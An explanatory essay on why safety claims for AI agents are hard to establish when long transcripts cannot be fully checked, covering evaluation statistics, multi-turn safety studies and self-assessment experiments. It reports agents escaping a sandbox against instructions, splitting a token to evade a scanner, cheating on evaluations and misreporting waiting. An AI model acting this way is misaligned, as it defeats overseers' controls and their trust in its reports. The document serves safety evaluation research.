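# Can anyone establish that an AI system is safe enough to deploy when its long interactions cannot be fully checked?

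## What a deployment safety claim says, and why long interactions make it hard to check

A deployment safety claim is a statement that an AI system is safe enough to release for some use. Developers make these claims when they launch a model, and customers, regulators and outside evaluators have to decide how far to believe them. Developers usually support the claims with evaluations ("evals"), tests in which someone gives the system an input and grades what it does. When a chatbot answers one question, a person can read and judge the answer. But many newer systems are agents, which are models that use tools and take many actions towards a goal. The full record of an agent's messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results during a run is called a transcript. It can be longer than anyone has time to read.

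OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such run. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was trying out a model built to work alone for very long periods. It set the model to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a better way to lower the learning rate late in training. The improvement was real, and six later record submissions cite it. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the agent followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, blocked this, so the agent spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then published the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon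 closed the posting, but too late to stop other contestants from using the method.

OpenAI then had to decide whether staff could keep using systems like this one. The run was a success if judged only by its result, and OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole run, and restored limited internal access.

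### The parts of a claim

A complete claim about the repaired agent would name the system and its safeguards, the use, the harm, the rate of harm somebody is willing to tolerate, and the period. Here is an invented example: when OpenAI's own researchers use this model for machine-learning experiments over the next six months, in this sandbox and with a monitor that can pause a session, it will send company material outside without permission in no more than one session in 10,000. This claim may be false, but a reader can tell what evidence would count against it.

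A safety claim should specify the safeguards because the same model can reach users with different ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so a claim about "the model" doesn't specify which product it covers. The tested version may differ from both. In the incidents Anthropic reported in 2026 from its own evaluations, the models had run without the classifiers and monitoring that the company normally adds at release. Such a test can reveal a good deal about the model's tendencies but very little about how well the missing safeguards would have worked.

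A safety claim needs to specify the use it covers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately about harm from the company's internal use of its models and harm from customers' use, and rates catastrophe from outside use as less likely. The claim also needs to specify both the type and the severity of the harm. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since rewritten, limited its commitments to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent could publish private work every day without causing harm close to that scale.

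Developers leave the tolerated rate vague more often than any other part of the claim. The claims in the *Risk Report* use words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's release decisions are mostly good, complains that nobody can tell what higher score on the biology tests would have crossed the company's threshold. Numbers matter because a rate that sounds low can still produce many bad sessions. At a million sessions a week, one bad session in 10,000 comes to a hundred a week. A claim also needs a period, because the number of bad sessions depends on how long the system runs, and the volume, the users and the safeguards may all change in that time. OpenAI's statement that it had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access at least specifies a period and a type of use (limited,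 internal).

The claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" is less specific. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It names no harm and no tolerated rate, and if the predecessor was unsafe, the successor may be too. Even the direction of the comparison can depend on where people use the model. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges other points of view. Through the programming interface, it did so slightly less often than Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%), but on the company's own website, where a standing instruction asks for even-handedness, it did so more often (60.2% against 52.9%).

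### Two meanings of self-evaluation

People use "self-evaluation" to mean two things. One is a model judging its own work or conduct. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude returns the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Models also estimate whether they have completed a task correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that coding agents tend to overestimate how likely they are to have succeeded.

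The other is a company judging its own product, more clearly called "the developer's own assessment." Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI concedes in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on proxies. It treats how well these proxies carry over to unfamiliar situations as an open research question.

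A model's judgment of its own work and a company's judgment of its model can go wrong for different reasons. The model may repeat in its verdict the mistake it made in the work, while the company may be biased because it has a product to sell. Evidence that models misjudge their own code is therefore not evidence that companies misjudge their models, or vice versa. Both kinds of judgment sometimes appear in one document. The *Risk Report*, for example, includes a section in which Claude reviews Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Anthropic's models.

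### Task success is not safety

The speedrun agent did its task well but broke its instructions. Other agents fail at their task, and that failure doesn't show whether they are dangerous or harmless. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but the original authors rejected both manuscripts without hesitation.

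Inferring safety from task success requires a further argument. Sometimes a short one is enough, such as that if a model cannot carry out a dangerous task even when testers try hard to make it do so, it will not carry it out for a customer. Developers rely on this argument, but the LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objected in 2025 that they usually published strong-looking scores on dangerous tasks without explaining why those scores indicated safety.

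A different argument comes from the research agents, which over their six days ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. A model that stops following a page limit might also stop following an order to post only to Slack. This has some support from OpenAI, which found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour in line for longer. But the two instructions are different, and someone would have to test whether a model that stops following the first also stops following the second.

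A model can even pass an evaluation by cheating. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has caught models cheating on its agent evaluations, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how staff used AI tools to find the cheating in the transcripts. A good score on a safety test also does not necessarily show that a model is safe. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would do very well on a test that counts refusals, even though it would fail a person in crisis.

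### What length does to the evidence

A single-turn evaluation consists of a prompt, a response and a rule for grading, as Anthropic explains in an engineering post. In a multi-turn interaction, each step depends on earlier ones because the agent's actions change its environment. Two runs from the same prompt can diverge at the third step and have little in common by the three-hundredth. To learn how an agent behaves that late in a run, a tester has to get it there by a path that resembles real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to learn much from such results outside the settings of the test.

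Length also lets harm spread over steps that each look harmless. In conversation, people extract dangerous information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth, as Anthropic warns in the post that Ryan covers. Agents can do something similar without a human pushing them. In another of OpenAI's incidents, the agent noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The agent then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them while the program ran. The whole string never appeared in one place, so a filter that judges one action at a time probably wouldn't flag it. A person who read the transcript would have known, because the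 agent wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was getting round the scanner, but this behavior would be harder to catch in an agent that left no such note.

The transcripts are also very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one of the research runs from Kirgis and colleagues' study. The main agent launched helper agents 79 times, and together they generated about 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), 89% of them by the helpers. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks, to read everything generated in this six-day run.

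The final manuscript is far quicker to read than the transcript, but it does not show how the agents got there. Pilditch and colleagues searched public registries for its references and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 in the human authors' paper on the same question. A missing registry entry does not prove that an agent invented the reference, and someone would have to check the transcript to find out.

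Pilditch and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, use the term "observability envelope" for what an evaluator can reliably see or infer from an evaluation. This covers what the agent can do, how dependably it does it, where it fails and what tendencies it shows. The envelope depends not only on the transcript but also on what the evaluators know about the system's set-up, their methods of analysis and who interprets the evidence.

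They argue that it is shrinking for several reasons. A final score leaves out abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to game the test. Experts don't gain reading time as the volume of text grows. Long runs cost so much that evaluators can afford only a few, which makes chance hard to rule out. The result also depends on both the model and the software around it, so an evaluator may credit or blame the wrong one. The AI Security Institute has raised the first problem about its own reporting. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates, used alone, can hide important nuances. In *Beyond Pass/Fail*, a 2025 talk on the institute's work, Ududec described the problem as reporting what agents accomplish without showing how.

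### Scoring the checker

If nobody can read everything, the safety claim depends on checkers, which may be the agent itself, a human reviewer, or a second model that reads transcripts. Ten invented tasks can illustrate the few terms needed to judge a checker. After each task, but before the result is known, an agent estimates the probability that it succeeded. A reviewer then checks the work and flags what looks faulty.

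| Agent's stated chance of success | Tasks | Succeeded | Failed | Flagged by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | none |
| 70% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 (2 failures, 1 success) |

The "succeeded" and "failed" columns are the ground truth: the correct verdict on each case, which somebody knows independently of the checker under test.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The agent's calibration is poor here, because the tasks it gave a 90% chance of success succeeded 80% of the time, and those it gave a 70% chance succeeded only 40% of the time. Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the success rate, which for this agent is 80% minus 60%, or 20 percentage points.

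Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher scores than failures. The standard measure, AUROC, is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score, counting ties as half. The success scores higher in 12 of the 24 pairs and ties in 10, which gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent can be calibrated without being able to discriminate. If it estimated 60% every time, its average estimate would match its success rate exactly, but its estimates would not help find the four failures.

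The reviewer's detection rate is the share of real faults that the reviewer finds, in this case two of four, or 50%. The reviewer missed the other two, including the failure the agent was most confident about.

All of these figures need the ground-truth columns, and for a real run another checker usually fills them in. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on one Claude model flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier, not the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches. Suppose that 100 conversations are truly harmful and that the classifier catches 50 of them and flags nothing else. Self-assessment then catches 39 of those 50 and an unknown number of the other 50, so its real detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 89%. The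 classifier may well miss some harmful conversations, since Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

Asking the same checker again does not show that its answer is right either. Pilditch and colleagues had a model label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by type of research activity, and all five labels agreed for about 82% of them. They note that this agreement shows the labels are stable, but that only a comparison with ground truth, usually an expert's validated judgement, could show they are right. The judging model also produces more text that someone has to verify. Anthropic likewise advises developers to check AI graders against human experts, but experts miss things too, and someone has to measure how often. This chain of checking ends only with cases where a person knows the answer without having had to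 look for it, for example because they planted the fault. In every other case, the claim that a system is safe depends on the claim that whoever checked it would have noticed if it were unsafe.

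## What tests of long conversations can prove

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations, checks each one correctly and finds no failures. The model may still fail sometimes, because a test of any size can miss a rare fault by chance. The developer can use simple statistics to calculate how high a failure rate the test could plausibly have missed.

### The limit on a clean result

If each test conversation has a probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all n conversations pass is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of p if all n conversations would pass less than 5% of the time, so the largest value they cannot reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. If all n conversations pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule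 of three.

The upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean conversations is 0.1%. If the product then handles a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The true rate might be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 conversations would take 30,000 clean conversations, and supporting a claim of no more than one failure a day in this product would take three million. If one of the n test conversations fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

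Developers can reach these numbers with short chats, which they can generate by the thousand, but reaching them with agents is much harder. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their research runs a budget of $3,000. At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost $9 million, and the result would still only support a bound of 0.1%.

The rule also requires independent tests that resemble real use. Suppose the 3,000 conversations are 30 rewordings each of 100 scenarios, and that all the rewordings of a scenario pass or fail together. Then n is really 100 and the bound is 3%. When OpenAI finds a type of failure, it often builds a fixed set of tests for it and tracks the scores across model generations. Such a set is good for noticing that an old fault has come back, but it isn't a random sample of what customers do, so passing every test in it doesn't put a bound of 3/n on failures in use. A model may also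 detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Faults that the checker misses

The calculation so far assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose instead that the checker catches a fraction s of them. If a conversation fails with probability p, the developer records a failure with probability p × s. When n conversations produce no recorded failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on p × s, and therefore 3/(ns) on p. If the checker catches half the failures, 3,000 conversations with no recorded failures still allow a failure rate of up to 0.2%, or 2,000 failures a day. If the checker catches a tenth of them, the bound is 1%.

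The developer cannot learn s from the same unverified transcripts, because they show only how often a failure both occurs and is detected. A perfect model would produce 3,000 transcripts with no flags, however good or bad the checker was. A model that fails in one conversation in 20 would also produce no flags if the checker didn't recognize that kind of failure, and about 150 bad conversations would go undetected.

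A second checker can help a little. If two checkers each find some faults, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. But this works only if they miss faults independently. Two checkers who miss the same kinds of fault may still agree almost perfectly about everything else. If neither finds any faults, there is no overlap from which to make an estimate.

Testers can measure s by planting faults, but the rule of three then applies to the checker as well. A checker who catches all 20 planted faults could still be missing up to 14% of similar faults by the exact formula, or 15% by the rule of three. The planted faults also need to be as hard to spot as real ones, which includes having a similar amount of text around them.

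### From one turn to two hundred

If a model has the same chance h of failing at every turn, whatever happened before, its chance of failing at least once in T turns is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h = 0.1%, the model would pass about 999 in 1,000 single-turn tests but fail in about 18% of 200-turn conversations.

If the assumption were true, nobody would need to run long tests. A developer could run 600,000 single-turn tests, find no failures, and conclude that h is at most five in a million. Over 200 turns, that gives a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the same bound as from 3,000 clean conversations of 200 turns each. Single replies are also much easier to check than long transcripts.

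But the formula can greatly underestimate or overestimate the risk. Suppose that a model never fails in the first 20 turns and has a 1% chance of failing at each turn after that. Single-turn tests would find no failures, but 84% of 200-turn conversations would contain one. Or suppose that one conversation in 100 carries a 10% risk of failure at every turn and the rest carry none. The average risk per turn would be 0.1%, but only about 1% of 200-turn conversations would contain a failure, and those would contain about 20 each. Which of these patterns is closest to the truth is an empirical question.

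### What researchers have measured

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three small models with 3 to 26 billion parameters. All three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model received one of two harmful requests, either for medical guidance that should come from a professional or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automated classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

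In the shorter experiment, the two copies each produced two alternatives at every step, and Salmani and Lewis followed every branch up to the model's sixth reply. They did this ten times for each model and request. In the longer experiment, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations up to the 51st reply for each model and request.

| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
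|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points by the sixth reply and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45. If each reply had the same independent chance of being unsafe, the three figures in each row would be about equal. For these models, a test of six replies would have revealed most of the decline, while a single-turn test would have missed it entirely. The share of conversations in which every reply was safe must be lower than these figures.

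The perfect first scores are also weaker evidence than they look. In the shorter experiment, each score is based on only 20 replies (two in each of ten trees), so a score of 100% is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The thousands of branches deeper in the trees don't solve this problem, because branches of the same tree share much of their history and so are not independent conversations.

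The decline could have come from the simulated user getting more aggressive. To check, Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the user's messages, which generally became safer while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the history matters. The model's earlier concessions stay in the text from which it generates the next reply, and may make another concession more likely. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a message that looks harmless to a classifier can still pursue the harmful goal. The classifier may also rate a late reply as less safe because of the conversation around it, and no human checked the labels. The experiment used two requests and a simulated user who never gives up, so it shows that such a decline can happen, but not how common it is.

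Larger commercial models have stayed safer, at least over three turns. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations about medical ethics, based on 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Two language models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. All three models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

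The worst results came from models that developers had trained further on medical material, three of which scored below 4 by the third turn. Liu and colleagues compared two of these with the general models they were built from. Medical training lowered the average score from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. A safety result for a base model therefore may not carry over to a version that a customer has adapted, even if the customer only meant to add medical knowledge.

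The requests become more harmful from one turn to the next, so the fall from 9.5 to 5.5 by the third reply may reflect harder questions as well as a longer conversation. A median score also can't go into the 3/n formula, because it doesn't show how many conversations ended in a serious failure. And the two scoring models agreed far better about which models were safer (a correlation of 0.975) than about individual replies (0.643). This agreement is good enough for ranking models, but an upper bound on rare failures depends on getting the individual verdicts right.

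*SafeMT* comes closer to isolating the effect of length. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) built this benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) by turning each of 2,000 harmful requests with images into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. They tested 17 models, most of them open-weight and all now old. The models gave unsafe responses to between 11% and 41% of the requests with a single prompt, and to between 42% and 57% at eight turns. For every model, most of the rise had come by the fourth turn, and five of the 17 did slightly better at six turns than at four.

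GPT-4o's unsafe rate, for example, rose from 15% with a single prompt to 36%, 47%, 49% and 51% at two, four, six and eight turns. If only the last reply was judged, a constant chance of an unsafe reply per turn would give 15% at every length. If the whole dialogue was judged, it would give 28% at two turns and 74% at eight. The measured rates fit neither pattern, since they jumped early and then levelled off, roughly as they did for Salmani and Lewis's models.

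However, other language models wrote these dialogues, and Zhu and colleagues removed refusals to keep them risky, so the rates don't show how often real conversations would become that risky. They also counted financial, legal and health replies as unsafe if they lacked a disclaimer that they were not professional advice. All 17 models had unsafe rates above 65% on financial advice, and some of those failures may be due to missing disclaimers.

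Conversation length may also change how models rank on safety. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 older open-weight models on 715 single-turn cases and 100 four-turn conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. InternLM2.5-20B fell from first on single turns to third on conversations, GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. A developer who compares two models only on single-turn tests could therefore release the one that does worse in conversation.

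This evidence is only moderately strong. The two parts of the benchmark contain different cases, and rankings vary somewhat between any two sets of cases. The automatic judge gave the same score as a human on 73% of 150 cases, and when they differed, the judge's score was nearly always harsher. The more detailed results come from very few conversations. GLM-4-32B, the top-ranked model, scored below zero (meaning it made the risk worse) in six of ten conversations where the user appealed to loyalty or secrecy. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

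### Errors that persist in agent runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating agents. Claude read the runs and recorded where each error began. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

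Later steps in such a run clearly don't each have the same, independent chance of going wrong. But the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed an early mistake and recovered. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often errors persist in general. Most of the errors in the sample were also mistakes in doing the task rather than dangerous acts.

One run they describe, from a simulated software company, shows why a "chance of failure per turn" is hard to define. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions but only two changes to anything outside the agent, the renamed account and the misdirected message. If a tester counts the renaming as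 the one safety failure, the failure rate is about 1% per action, and it would have been lower if the agent had waited longer. For agents, counting the actions that could do damage may make more sense than counting turns.

### Making the test measure the right thing

Several of these problems appear in Anthropic's November 2026 advice on evaluations. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of what the model can do. The user may want the harm, or it may be accidental, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose.

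Anthropic recommends multi-turn tests. In related criteria, it asks for conversations that vary in tone and situation, and in which the risk escalates or the context shifts. It also asks that the testers' method of access to the model and the test environment match the risk the claim is about. By this standard, a three-turn chat test is weak evidence about an agent that will run for a day with access to a company's files. OpenAI says it is still working to extend its evaluations to longer interactions.

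The advice also covers construct validity, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure. The count of missing disclaimers in *SafeMT* lacks this validity if the claim is about people coming to harm. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones, so that a model that refuses everything doesn't score well. Ryan reports that the company wants measurement specialists to decide how to sample and score the responses, and subject experts to decide what a good response is. Under the criteria, when an AI model does the grading, a vague quality should be split into parts that each get their own pass or fail.

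Anthropic advises developers to compare AI graders with human experts. For the rule of three, the useful result of that comparison is s, the grader's detection rate on serious failures. High overall agreement can hide a low detection rate. If 1% of replies are dangerous, a grader that calls every reply safe will agree with a perfect expert 99% of the time but detect none of the dangerous replies, so its s is zero.

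Anthropic says developers should also report statistical uncertainty. This would help readers see when a difference between two models is noise, but the usual error bars account only for chance in which conversations were sampled. If a grader flags ten failures in 1,000 conversations, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. But if the grader finds only half the failures, the best estimate is 2%, outside that interval. The interval also doesn't account for differences between test conversations and real ones.

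Finally, Anthropic asks developers to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the results, which can change with details as small as the order of the answer options. Among the failed agent runs, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs of one system, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have blamed the agents.

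Following all of this advice at once is difficult. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need it. These changes make testing safer, but an agent in a closed environment is less like the one customers will use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed. A developer can learn more from the same tests by measuring how close each one came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the harmful behaviour. A request that draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries will almost always pass an ordinary test, which samples one reply, but it may lead to harmful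 replies when many people send requests like it.

Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it to forecast the highest score among the number of requests expected after release.

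Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has one of one in 10,000, or 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then draw a harmful reply about 1.7% of the time, although the developer may never have seen one in testing.

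Jones and colleagues tried this with requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now old models. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Over all the sizes they tried, forecasts for the single worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have been far off.

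The method gets past the 3/n limit by adding assumptions. It assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as requests after release, so the forecast doesn't cover a new kind of request that becomes popular later. It also assumes that users don't change their next attempt in response to the last reply, and that the straight line continues well beyond the data. The line is fitted to ten points, so a few unusual requests in the test set can change its slope.

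Long conversations make these assumptions even less plausible, because people adapt from turn to turn. Measuring the risk also takes more work. A tester could freeze a transcript at turn 199 and sample the next reply 1,000 times, which would give a good estimate of the risk at turn 200 after that history. But the tester would still need a fair sample of the histories that real users and agents produce, and each one takes 199 turns to generate.

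A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also estimates a risk for each request and uses the results to forecast the worst case among new ones. If F is the share of requests whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. The experiment used 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, 7,725 in all, with 30% used for estimation and 70% to represent deployment. The forecasts were reliable at several thresholds, but the test was much easier than forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000 because the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the estimation set. Unless all the paraphrases of a request were kept on the same side of the split, many of the "unseen" requests were also rewordings of ones used for estimation.

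Both methods still depend on a person or program recognizing harmful replies. If a classifier never detects a certain kind of harm, repeated sampling will put that harm's elicitation probability at zero for every request in the test set, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

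## Experiments on models judging their own work

The least expensive way for a developer to check a model's work is to have the same model rate it. This adds almost no expense because the model has already processed the whole transcript. If the ratings were accurate, the developer could accept the highly rated runs and have people check the rest. Researchers have tested this mostly on programming tasks, where they can compare the ratings with the results of hidden tests.

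### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues) tested three models on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. All three companies have since released stronger models. Each attempt took up to about 15 minutes and produced a patch, a proposed set of changes to the code.

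The researchers had separate agents estimate the probability of success at several points. One agent saw only the task and the original code. Another read the unfinished run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. A third reviewed the finished patch, and a fourth did the same but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. These agents all ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the patch, and they had read-only access so that they couldn't see the test results. The experiment therefore measures how well a model judges work by another copy of itself, which is slightly different from how an agent rates work it has just finished.

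The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after seeing the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was far too high. When the models reviewed a finished patch in the ordinary way, overconfidence was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

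Discrimination matters more to a developer who has to choose which patches a person should check, and on this measure the reviewers did little better than chance. The best of the three ordinary reviews, by GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 0.58. If its scores for working and broken patches follow two bell curves of equal width, a person who checked the lower-rated half of the patches would find about 54% of the broken ones, compared with 50% for a random half.

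For all three models, discrimination was slightly better before the judging agent had seen any patch. With only 100 tasks, the difference may be due to chance. Claude's AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The reviewer of a finished patch has the same information plus the patch itself, but there is no sign that seeing the patch helped.

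The estimates fell as the models worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% at the second and 17% at the third, which is below its actual success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini from 87% to 67%. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". On average, the estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other, so falling confidence was a poor sign that a run would fail. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. With the other two models, a developer who stopped every run in which confidence dropped would have stopped successful and failing runs at about the same rate.

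Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. In 87% of cases, the judging agents from all three companies agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### What looking for bugs and recalibration can fix

Telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model. The share of failed patches that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%, though each review cost more than twice as much ($0.52 against $0.23). One failed patch, for the online library catalogue OpenLibrary, added a missing field to a list. The ordinary reviewer gave this small change 85% because it looked right. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the field through the program, found that a later function would drop it from the output, and gave the patch 25%.

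An average can also fall because the reviewer lowers every score, whether or not it has found anything. GPT-5.2-Codex did this, lowering its estimates by 12 points for broken patches and 11 points for working ones. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points for broken patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. These larger gaps suggest that Gemini and Claude found real faults, but neither gap is statistically significant.

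If all the scores are too high by about the same amount, a standard statistical correction called Platt scaling can lower them without a longer review. It replaces each raw score x with 1/(1 + e^(−(ax + b))), where a and b are the numbers that best fit a set of known outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews and measured the result by expected calibration error (ECE). ECE sorts the estimates into groups of similar size, takes the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. The ECE was 0.42 for the ordinary review, 0.30 for the review that looked for bugs, and 0.01 for the ordinary review after Platt scaling.

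The correction removed nearly all the miscalibration but did not help a developer choose which patches to check. As long as a is positive, a higher raw score always becomes a higher corrected score, so the patches stay in the same order and the AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the raw scores carry so little information, most of the corrected scores must be close to 35%, the overall success rate. A developer can use that figure to decide whether the agent is worth using at all, but it gives almost no help in finding the 65 broken patches among the 100.

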